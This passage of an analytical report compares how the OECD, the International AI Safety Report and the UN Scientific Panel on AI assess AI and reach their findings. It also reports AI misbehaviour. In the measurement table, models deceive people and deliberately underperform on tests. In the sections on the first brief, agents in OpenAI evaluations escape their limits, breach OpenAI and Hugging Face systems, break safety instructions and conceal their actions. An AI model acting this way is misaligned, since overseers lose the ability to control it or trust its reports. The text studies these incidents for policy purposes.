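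The OECD and the ILO agree that clerical work is the most exposed to AI. Squicciarini, of UNESCO, and her co-authors reached the same result with a third index, for which language models assessed how suitable each task was for AI. The finding is therefore fairly solid as a statement of what AI could technically do, but weaker as a prediction about employment, which none of the three indices was designed to measure.

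### Problems with putting AI on a ladder

The OECD's levels are ordinal, meaning they rank capabilities without fixing the distance between them. The nine ratings average 2.4, but this average is meaningless because it depends on how the levels are numbered. If the OECD had numbered them 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11, the order would be the same but the average would be 5.1.

The OECD describes the levels as differing in kind and not merely in degree, and it sensibly publishes the nine ratings separately, without an average. The gap index, however, adds up gaps across the scales, so it treats a missing level in language as equal to a missing level in manipulation. Scores of 6.4 for social workers and 0.8 for office staff therefore don't mean that social workers are eight times as far from automation. The broad order from office staff to social workers is probably reliable, but the difference between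 2.5 for food service and 2.6 for sales is too small to use.

Levels also don't match across scales. Three scales touch on hallucination, in which language models invent facts. On the knowledge scale, systems overcome it at level 5. The language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but on the metacognition scale, systems critically evaluate what they know at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise this, but also argues that the variety reflects real differences of opinion about how hard hallucination is to fix.

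Uneven abilities are harder to score. A language model can take a problem described in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability on the problem-solving scale, but the OECD experts found it brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem it could handle. The overall problem-solving rating of 2 comes from a different technology, rule-based programs that plan deliveries or check designs for errors. On the social scale, ChatGPT and the robot dog AIBO both get a 2 for nearly opposite reasons. ChatGPT remembers conversations well but has no body, while AIBO has a body but little skill at solving social problems.

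The nine ratings draw on different systems, combining the language of a chatbot, the planning of a logistics program, the inventiveness of AlphaZero and the dexterity of a factory robot. Nobody can buy a single machine with all these abilities. The OECD says that the ratings reflect the state of the art, that any particular system may lack some of the abilities, and that narrow abilities may not be easy to combine. This matters for the gap index because an employer who wants to automate a job needs all the abilities in one working product, so a gap near zero may overstate what is available. The OECD adds that the indicators are too broad for judging specific applications, so a hospital or a tax office would still have to test the system it planned to buy.

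Experts can also disagree, and the ratings don't show by how much. The metacognition scale places GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3, but the summary table gives only level 2. The creativity chapter lists recent generative models as an example of AI that produces novel and surprising work, yet a few lines later it describes most generative systems as struggling to surprise anyone. The summary then lists language models as typical level 2 systems and attributes the level 3 rating to AlphaZero. Fourteen people wrote the social interaction scale, but the manipulation scale and the one for knowledge, learning and memory each had a single author.

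The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree with its judgements and invites them to say so. Its best remedy is a planned monthly survey of experts, modelled on a University of Chicago panel that publishes each economist's answer to each question. If the OECD does the same, a minister could see whether the experts behind a rating of 3 nearly all agreed or were split between 2 and 4.

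## How is the International AI Safety Report written?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the research in prose and does not give AI a rating, so a good deal depends on who chooses the words. The principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) formally give the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording.

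The British government issued these rules for the first report, whose interim version came out in May 2024, and planned to update them before any later report. But in July 2025, while Bengio's team was preparing the second edition, the UK government's official notice about the series, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still summarised the same principles. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes a process that broadly matches them.

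### Who writes the report and who reviews it

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. The team had two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and 28 other writers, mostly from universities and research institutes. Twenty-four senior figures advised them, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the senior advisers, to the Expert Advisory Panel (nominees of governments and international organisations), and to companies and civil society groups. Eighteen companies took part, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their inside knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but the list of reviewers doesn't show what any of them wanted to change. At least five of the civil society reviewers,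 including the Carnegie Endowment and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had a staff member or affiliate among the writers.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. A July 2025 list of the panel, published by the UK government under the title *International AI Safety Report*, shows that roughly half of the countries had picked someone in a government post, such as Canada's chief science adviser. Most of the other nominees came from universities and research bodies, though Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony. The United States had a nominee on that list but none on the 2026 panel. Members are expected both to check the findings and to promote them in their own countries, and these roles conflict slightly.

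Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report. Bengio and the secretariat try to find wording that everyone on the panel accepts. If they fail, Bengio decides, so a government's nominee cannot remove a finding. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

### What "full discretion" means

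Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion over its content". If a nominee comments that a passage overstates the danger of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the writers decide whether to act on the comment. Under the IPCC's line-by-line approval, the nominee's government could hold up such a passage in the summary.

The chair and writers have discretion over the report's content, but outside feedback can still influence it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the page that launched the first full edition, states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It then adds that the chair and writers considered all the feedback, some of it from industry, and included it where needed. If a company's comment changed a paragraph, the company influenced the content. It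 would be more accurate to say that no company or government had a veto.

The secretariat also influences the report, but less visibly. Nine of the 14 staff named in the 2026 edition are from the UK AI Security Institute, and five are from Mila. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on which writers to recruit, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers. Staff who summarize dozens of comments for busy writers can affect which ones get attention, even if nobody tells them to. None of this shows that Britain has altered a finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it had.

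### The rules for evidence

The writers may use scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence. They may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves fast, but they must use only "high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The rules don't define high quality, so the writers have to judge it themselves. For the 2026 edition, they considered evidence published before December 2025, two months before the report came out. They cited 1,451 references in 220 pages, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

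A stricter rule would have excluded much of what researchers know about current models, since peer review can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. The drawback of the looser rule is that some findings depend on what companies choose to publish. For instance, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states are using AI in cyberattacks, citing security analyses by AI companies.

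The rules also require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they don't. The IPCC attaches probabilities to certain words, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. Bengio and colleagues mostly describe expert opinion instead, with phrases such as "most experts agree" and "experts disagree", and they list gaps in the evidence for each topic. These phrases are easy to read but imprecise. For example, they cite no survey for their list of things that most experts agree AI can do, so a reader can't tell whether "most" means 55% or 95%.

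The evidence is thin partly because the 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI, where scientists know least. Bengio and colleagues chose this focus to help governments where what they call the evidence dilemma is worst. A government that regulates early may pick the wrong measures because so little is known, while one that holds out for solid proof may find that the harm has already happened. Some emerging risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, are well documented, but evidence on risks from future systems has to come from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

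### What the 2026 edition found

The main finding on capabilities is that they kept improving quickly but unevenly through 2025. Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged" because a system may solve a very hard problem but fail at a simple one. The table pairs some of their main results with the limits they reported, all as of late 2025.

| Area | What leading systems could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
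| Mathematics | Solve five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score | Accuracy can drop when a problem contains irrelevant information |
| Software | Complete tasks of just over two hours (in human working time) with 50% success | 80% success only on tasks of about half an hour |
| Cybersecurity | Find 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition | Unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
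| Language and culture | Converse fluently in many languages | In one study, 79% correct on everyday American culture and 12% on Ethiopian |
| Robotics | Follow a command such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting | Poor performance with odd-shaped objects and unexpected events |

The length of the software tasks that AI is said to complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" here appears to mean 80% of the time. In its press release, the International AI Safety Report (2026) instead announced that AI could complete some software tasks of "multiple hours", which is also true, but about half of the attempts at tasks that long fail. A minister who read only the release would get a more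 impressive picture of AI's abilities from the same evidence.

Bengio and colleagues list AI's strengths and weaknesses side by side rather than averaging them into an overall score. The things they say AI cannot do include carrying out a project of several days alone and solving mathematics problems that need new insight. Later models have made parts of this list out of date. They also give examples of AI doing worse in practice than it seems to. In one study, experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. In another case, an ordinary pop-up ad on a website derailed an agent's whole task.

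### Forecasts and scenarios

The January 2025 edition ran to nearly 300 pages. Bengio and colleagues made the 2026 edition shorter and narrower in scope, and they discussed the future more explicitly.

Part of the report consists of forecasts by experts. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% of them by 2030. A pilot study asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Although the two groups disagree, their forecasts are useful to governments because even an 8% chance of such a change is large enough to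 plan for.

Other projections extend past trends and need more care. The International AI Safety Report notes that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by roughly 3,000 by 2030. The same chapter also says it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. A 125-fold increase is only three years of growth at the current rate, so a reader planning for electricity demand would need to know which figure to use.

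The OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, AI quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of human help. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks on a computer. If progress continues at the recent pace, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag.

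Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement on which is most likely. A finance ministry therefore can't use them to predict what will happen, but it can use them to test a plan. For example, a retraining scheme that makes sense only if progress stalls is a poor choice.

### The Key Updates

By the autumn of 2025 the first full edition was badly out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged this in the title of an article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They responded with the Key Update, a short report on whatever has changed most since the last full edition.

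The October 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) covered AI capabilities and their implications for several risks. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from under 5% for models released in early 2024 to about 26% by August 2025. The length of software task that AI could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The update also warned that models showed up to 35% word-for-word overlap with the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, which suggests they had memorised some of them.

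A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. In it, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on the October update. The update's contributor pages also list 23 senior advisers and five other people who commented, but they don't describe separate rounds of review like the ones for the full report. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) lists four Australian contributors to the November update from civil society and industry, so outside groups had at least some part in it. Readers can reasonably treat an update as the work of the team behind the full report, but they have less information about how thoroughly others checked it.

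### Criticisms and answers

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, objects that the section on reducing risk deals mainly with technical methods. It argues that reliability is not the same as safety. A model that reads X-rays accurately could still harm patients if a hospital gave its doctors no time to question the results, and a better model wouldn't fix that. The first edition had already conceded that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. The 2026 edition partly meets the objection with sections on institutional problems and on how societies can absorb and recover from harm, but it still devotes much of its space to how models work and how developers test and restrict them.

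Another complaint is that governments need an assessment of AI's benefits as well as its risks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the benefits in medicine, science and education but don't assess them in the same depth. They reply that the governments at Bletchley asked for a report on risk, and that understanding the risks helps institutions respond in proportion. This is a fair account of the mandate, but it means the report alone isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should adopt AI.

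The 2026 report's narrower focus also has drawbacks. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, stressed fair access to computing power and data, but the report has no section on either. It also has no section on the concentration of power. Bengio, speaking as a researcher and not as chair, complained in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to build monopolies, or how politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on office.

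States have a limited say, so a government that dislikes a finding can fairly point out that it never agreed to it. The writers defend this arrangement on grounds of independence. Bengio made a related argument at a UN briefing in July 2026, when he said that policy recommendations would make the UN Scientific Panel's work "very politicized", according to the UN's automatic transcript. The same reasoning applies to letting governments edit the text. It does not explain why one government should host most of the secretariat. The British government has treated that role as temporary, and in 2025 it committed to provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home".

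### The series and the UN panel since February 2026

No further edition or Key Update seems to have followed in the months after February 2026. The Australian government's page, revised in June, mentions only the two updates from 2025. In September, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard was still covering the February edition as news, after its release at a university in Kenya (*AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*).

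The UN Scientific Panel, co-chaired by Bengio, published twice in that time. Its September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems served much the same purpose as a Key Update, but covered a single incident. The only formal link between the two series is the UN's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. The planned division between frontier risks and broader ones is already blurred.

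The two reports define loss of control differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It found that the conditions for this (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it) had occurred together that summer. Seven months of progress and a real incident explain some of the difference between these findings. But people did stop the OpenAI agents, so the incident would not have met the February definition.

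## How does the UN Scientific Panel reach its findings?

The UN Scientific Panel's forty members draft collectively, so they have to negotiate the text among themselves. They had four months to do this for their first report. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, has a chair who can settle disagreements over wording.

### What the mandate asks for

Resolution 79/325 requires the panel to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that, besides publishing thematic briefs, it may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

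The panel chooses the subjects of its briefs, though governments can suggest some. When the co-chairs spoke to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, the European Union proposed nine topics, including children, education, cybersecurity and the environment, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel has since published two briefs, one on a security incident and one on how countries can build their own AI capacity.

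The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, but the boundary is hard to draw because the same ability can serve several purposes. For example, an AI system that is good at programming can also help someone attack software. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel had left out military applications but had covered what criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups might do. A defence ministry can therefore learn from the panel how a gang might use AI to break into a power company, but not how a foreign army might.

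### From the first meeting to the report

After their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members chose seven themes and formed a working group for each:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- its use in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

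Each member ranked the groups by where they thought they could contribute most. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. The whole panel met online every week.

In April the members met in person in Madrid, with less than three months left. Bengio credits this meeting with settling the report's structure and scope. It also led to a small editorial group that made urgent decisions about the text and included at least one volunteer from each working group. By the end, most members had two or three panel meetings a week.

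According to the UN's transcript of the 1 July launch, Ressa said the panel had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures that ran through May. The panel saved time by building on earlier reviews. Ressa had told the General Assembly that the panel relied on the International AI Safety Report's synthesis of impacts and risks.

The panel seems to have had little time for outside review. In June, Bengio described consulting outside experts as something the panel might do later. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, sends its drafts to specialists, companies, civil society groups and government nominees. The UN panel's open working groups partly make up for this, because a computer scientist could check what the economists had written. But forty people who write a report together are more likely to miss the same problems than readers who had no part in writing it.

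The panel reviewed other people's findings and judged how far to rely on them, but it did not repeat the tests. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, overstated the result when he called the realities described in the report "independently verified" in a United Nations press release.

### What the report says AI can do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes rapid progress that is accelerating in some areas. It reports rising scores on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, and FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning on which the best result went from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Newer models have since passed that figure. The report also lists AI's main weaknesses: it is still unreliable, gets facts wrong, works less well in many languages, and struggles with physical tasks and projects with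 many steps.

One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel concludes that, if this continues, AI agents will soon complete work that takes programmers days or weeks.

The two ends of that range lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an agent can complete a two-hour task today. If the task length doubles every seven months, in two years the agent will handle a task of less than three working days. If it doubles every four months, the agent will handle a task of about three working weeks. A government planning for the effects on employment would need to prepare for both.

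The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that, in the longer term, the panel expects AI to help improve itself and to converge with quantum computing and biotechnology. It adds that shortages of energy and good data may slow growth. At the launch, Bengio stressed the uncertainty, saying that companies could stop making progress the following month or AI could speed up its own development. He said societies were not ready for the faster path.

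The panel also separates what a system can do from whether anyone should use it for a particular job. Language models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text, and users often mistake confidence for reliability. In hospitals, general-purpose AI cuts the time staff spend on documentation. But about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, so people may also consult the same systems for a diagnosis, where a mistake can do serious harm.

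The results of using AI also depend on the services around it. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat the people it identified. A health ministry that bought the software would also need clinics to treat patients.

### Six reasons why AI is hard to measure

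The panel lists six difficulties in measuring AI.

| Difficulty | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Companies know more than outsiders | Developers largely design the safety tests and choose most of the data that governments see |
| Memorised answers | A model scores well on a published test but fails on similar new questions |
| Tests that are too easy | Nearly perfect scores no longer separate a very capable model from a better one |
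| Deception | A system misleads people about its knowledge, plans or abilities |
| Awareness of being tested | A model does worse on purpose when a test looks for dangerous abilities |
| AI agents | Testers lack good methods for long, independent tasks, and several agents together can fail in new ways |

Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, while a model that recognises a test and holds back looks less capable. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore mean that the model can't do the task, or that it can but held back. This ambiguity matters most to a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release.

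The panel describes several partial remedies. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private so that models can't memorise the answers. They are also replacing fixed quizzes with tests in which a system completes a job in a working environment. These tests cost more to build, and few organisations have invested enough in them. Researchers are trying to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of incidents, which can show how systems behave after release.

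On this basis the panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It is clearly serious, but the case that it can be overcome is weaker, because most of these remedies need money that few have spent or access that companies control. Monitoring after release is especially difficult for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't see how people use them.

The panel's only chart of progress plots three benchmarks, and on one of them, GPQA Diamond, the best models already get nearly everything right. Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden object to the panel's reliance on test scores in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They argue that the panel criticises companies for assessing themselves but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without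 explaining how it corrects for this.

The objection is partly fair. The chart uses data from Epoch AI, a research group, so the panel did not simply copy companies' announcements. But the panel should have said which scores developers reported themselves and how much less weight it gave them.

### What "broad consensus" means

In a disclaimer at the front of the report, the members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". They presumably meant "unanimous", not "unilateral". The disclaimer doesn't specify how many members had to support a finding.

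In June, the EU asked how the panel would settle scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them. Ressa replied that any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a formulation, and that "dissent stays visible". Other members may have been able to see this dissent, but the public has only the general disclaimer.

At the launch, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum that all the members agreed on. She said that forty scientists who have to agree build towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. This is a sensible account of how the group worked, but the disclaimer says members need not endorse every point, so the report is not a minimum that they all accept. A search for consensus also removes hopeful claims that some members doubt, as well as alarming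 ones. It would be safer to read the report as close to the middle of the panel's opinion.

The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Under that rule, a dispute gets into the report only if most members agree on how to describe it.

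This is the Umeå researchers' main complaint. Tucker and colleagues call the result a "smoothed broad consensus" and argue that disagreement among forty experts from different disciplines is normal and useful to readers. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority views and summaries of its meetings. Where experts differ, they want it to set out the competing positions and use fixed terms for the strength of the evidence, much as the IPCC does. One of the five researchers, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

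The panel does not seem to have replied to the article directly. The researchers had asked whether governments filter the panel's reports, and a September press release has since stated that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The panel's first thematic brief, also published since the article, reported that experts are sharply divided on whether AI could lead to human extinction, but it described experts in general, so readers still don't know how the panel's own members divide.

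At the launch, Bengio gave an example of how useful open disagreement can be. He said that when he asks economists why they reach different conclusions about AI and jobs, they typically turn out to have different ideas of how capable AI will become. A labour minister who knows this can see that another study of this year's job figures may not settle the argument, and that an unemployment forecast should come with its assumptions about AI.

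The Umeå researchers also object that the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers existing harms and inequality in less depth. The headings don't fully support this, since four of the eight sections in the report's main review of the evidence are about who develops AI, who benefits from it and what countries need in order to use it. The complaint that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics is stronger. Bengio has said only that the members chose the themes together, looking for those that mattered most to policy.

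### Keeping advice out of the report

Several reporters at the launch wanted recommendations. One asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release, and another suggested that climate scientists had achieved little by only describing the problem. Bengio answered that scientists deal with what is true, while policy also depends on what people want, and that mixing the two distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Ressa added that avoiding prescriptions makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

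In practice, the separation is less clear. At the same event, Ressa said the report's strongest directional claim was about democracy: the most urgent change in governance is to stop focusing on individual pieces of content and regulate the systems that manipulate people. She may well be right, but that is advice. Evidence can show that a recommendation algorithm spreads lies faster than moderators remove them, but deciding that this is the most urgent problem and that regulation is the answer also takes a judgement about free speech, cost and the role of the state.

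### How the members differ in emphasis

On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, several panel members spoke at an event in New York. A reporter asked them about recent warnings from former employees of AI companies. One former employee had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that scientists should work out what is known and what is not, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that the public hears either that killer robots are coming or that the risk hardly matters, when the truth is more nuanced. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts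 still disagree. He wanted a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

Barral, Bengio and Ressa did not reject the panel's findings. All three wanted a calmer debate, but for somewhat different reasons. Barral warned against fear, while Bengio wanted to keep severe risks in the discussion. Ressa usually focuses on a different danger. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), published in July, she placed information integrity at the centre of the struggle. She also used strong language there, speaking of an "information Armageddon".

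A broad consensus can include all of this because members can support the same sentence while worrying about different things. Agreement becomes harder when a text covers a single subject and members must decide how much importance to give it, as they did in the panel's first thematic brief.

### The first brief as a test of speed

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the day of the New York event, about two months after the incidents it assessed. In those incidents, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past the limits set for them and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

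The panel could work this quickly because others had already done the investigating. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and wider research. Using METR's work was clearly better than relying on the companies alone. If either company had kept quiet, or if no outside group had investigated, the panel would have had much less to assess.

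The brief came out as an "advance unedited version". The panel promised to post updated versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones, so that readers can follow the changes. This is a practical compromise between speed and care, but an official who quotes the first version in a speech may not return to see whether the passage has changed. The haste shows in the press release, where one quotation repeats a sentence.

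The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it did not treat the lack of an estimate as reassuring. It pointed out that people's success in stopping these agents doesn't show that they could stop more capable ones. Declining to give a number is reasonable after one incident, since there is no record of similar cases to calculate a rate from. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, and the International AI Safety Report has shown that expert forecasts can be informative even when the experts disagree. The panel could have asked its forty members for their own estimates and published the spread.

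It also avoided formal recommendations and instead described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, for instance by reporting incidents. The UN's own news service soon blurred this distinction by reporting that the panel had called for safeguards to be adapted, in a story republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The mistake was partly understandable, because in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, the panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

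The press release is also more dramatic than the panel's summary of the brief. In the summary, the panel treats the incident as an unusually clear warning about "one possible route" to losing control, but in the press release it concludes that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". One incident, even with other research behind it, supports the summary's claim better than the press release's.

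### Was it the model or the company?

The panel offered two explanations for the incident. It described neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. It considered misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, the more serious concern. It said current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

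Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel put these in the wrong order. They think the agents did what their developer had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They say that calling this a loss of control presents a company's failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery about the model.

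Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel states in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". But elsewhere it describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the agents' written reasoning and messages are only plausible text, not evidence of intentions.

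In July, Salvaggio (2026) had already made a similar complaint about the panel's Preliminary Report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He began, though, by approving of the report's statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what caused the incident. An agent that takes harmful shortcuts because its training rewarded only results is a standard example of misalignment, and the company chose the training. Finding a model misaligned therefore doesn't excuse its developer, just as finding a fault in a car's brakes doesn't excuse the manufacturer.

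The dispute over the agents' messages is real, but safety teams don't have to settle whether the agents had intentions. If certain messages reliably appear before an agent breaks a rule, a team can use them as a warning sign whether or not they reflect an intention. The panel's own Preliminary Report rightly cautions that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. It would have been more careful to apply that standard throughout the brief.

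The order of the explanations matters most for what governments do next. If the main problem was careless security, they can enforce ordinary duties of care and make companies pay for the damage. If training tends to produce agents that evade their instructions, good security will help for a while but may fail against more capable systems. The panel considers both explanations. The second is serious enough to deserve attention even if the first explains most of what happened in 2026.

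The critics have a stronger case on liability. The panel calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity, and it mentions that insurers could encourage caution. It then raises the difficulties of establishing who caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and handling losses too large for one company to cover. In this case the first difficulty looks manageable, because the agents were OpenAI's and the outside victim was known. The panel could have made that point without recommending a law. But the critics come close to asking it to put liability ahead of technical remedies, which would be harder to reconcile with a mandate that forbids it to prescribe policy.

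### The second brief

The panel's second brief, which was not prompted by an incident, came out in November 2026, just before an AI safety summit in Barbados. It addressed how a country without its own frontier models can still benefit from AI, a question that developing countries had pressed in June.

The panel concluded that building a frontier model is only one route to AI capacity. Countries can also use existing systems, adapt models that anyone can download, or build narrower systems for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel found that data has the highest reuse value but currently attracts the least investment. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

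The evidence also differed from that for the September brief, when the panel had to consider what one unusual event might mean for future systems. This time, it could compare things that countries had already tried, drawing on years of experience in several regions, including national training programmes, shared computing and language resources that local groups had developed. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that narrow applications have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

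Even so, the panel came closer to giving advice when it said, according to Xinhua, that the choice of technology should follow from the problem to be solved, the available resources and national priorities. Few governments would object, but this is a statement about what they should do. Spending more on data and less on computing power is also a political choice, because different companies and ministries would gain from it.

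The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested that countries taking these routes could avoid many of the risks of AI, according to Xinhua. That is plausible for a narrow system that screens eye scans or identifies crop diseases, but less convincing for an adapted open model. In July the panel had warned that adapting such models can weaken or remove their safeguards, and that their developers can't monitor misuse. The November brief also notes that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, which are often the languages a government would adapt a model to serve. It suggests building tests with native speakers, and a ministry would be wise to run them before releasing a model to the public.

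## Who are the experts, and what interests do they bring?

The UN Scientific Panel's findings depend a good deal on who its members are, because they have to agree on the text. The open call drew about 65 applicants for each of the 40 places. The members include a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a philosopher of technology, a physicist who studies radiation in space and a managing director at a Russian state-owned bank.

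### How the UN chose the forty

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* lists the criteria as expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes. UN employees could not apply, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates submitted a form in English and a CV of up to three pages. Governments could nominate people. The Secretary-General had to give these nominations "due consideration", but they did not guarantee a place.

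The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the applications. Guterres, in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, called this an "independent review". The reviewers may have been independent of the candidates, but all three bodies belong to the UN system and now supply staff for the panel's secretariat, so they had some reason to prefer people who would be easy to work with. There is no evidence that they acted on this, but outsiders can't check, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the criteria in its FAQ but doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed them.

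The General Assembly appointed all 40 of Guterres's candidates in a single vote, so a government that disliked one of them could not vote against that candidate alone.

The members are unpaid, so they do not depend on the UN for income. But this favours people whose employers will give them time for several meetings a week. A large university or company can do that more easily than a small charity.

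The OECD's project team recruited its 50 or more outside experts for particular jobs, such as writing or checking the vision scale. The International AI Safety Report had over 100 contributors for its 2026 edition, and its chair picks the writers and senior advisers himself.

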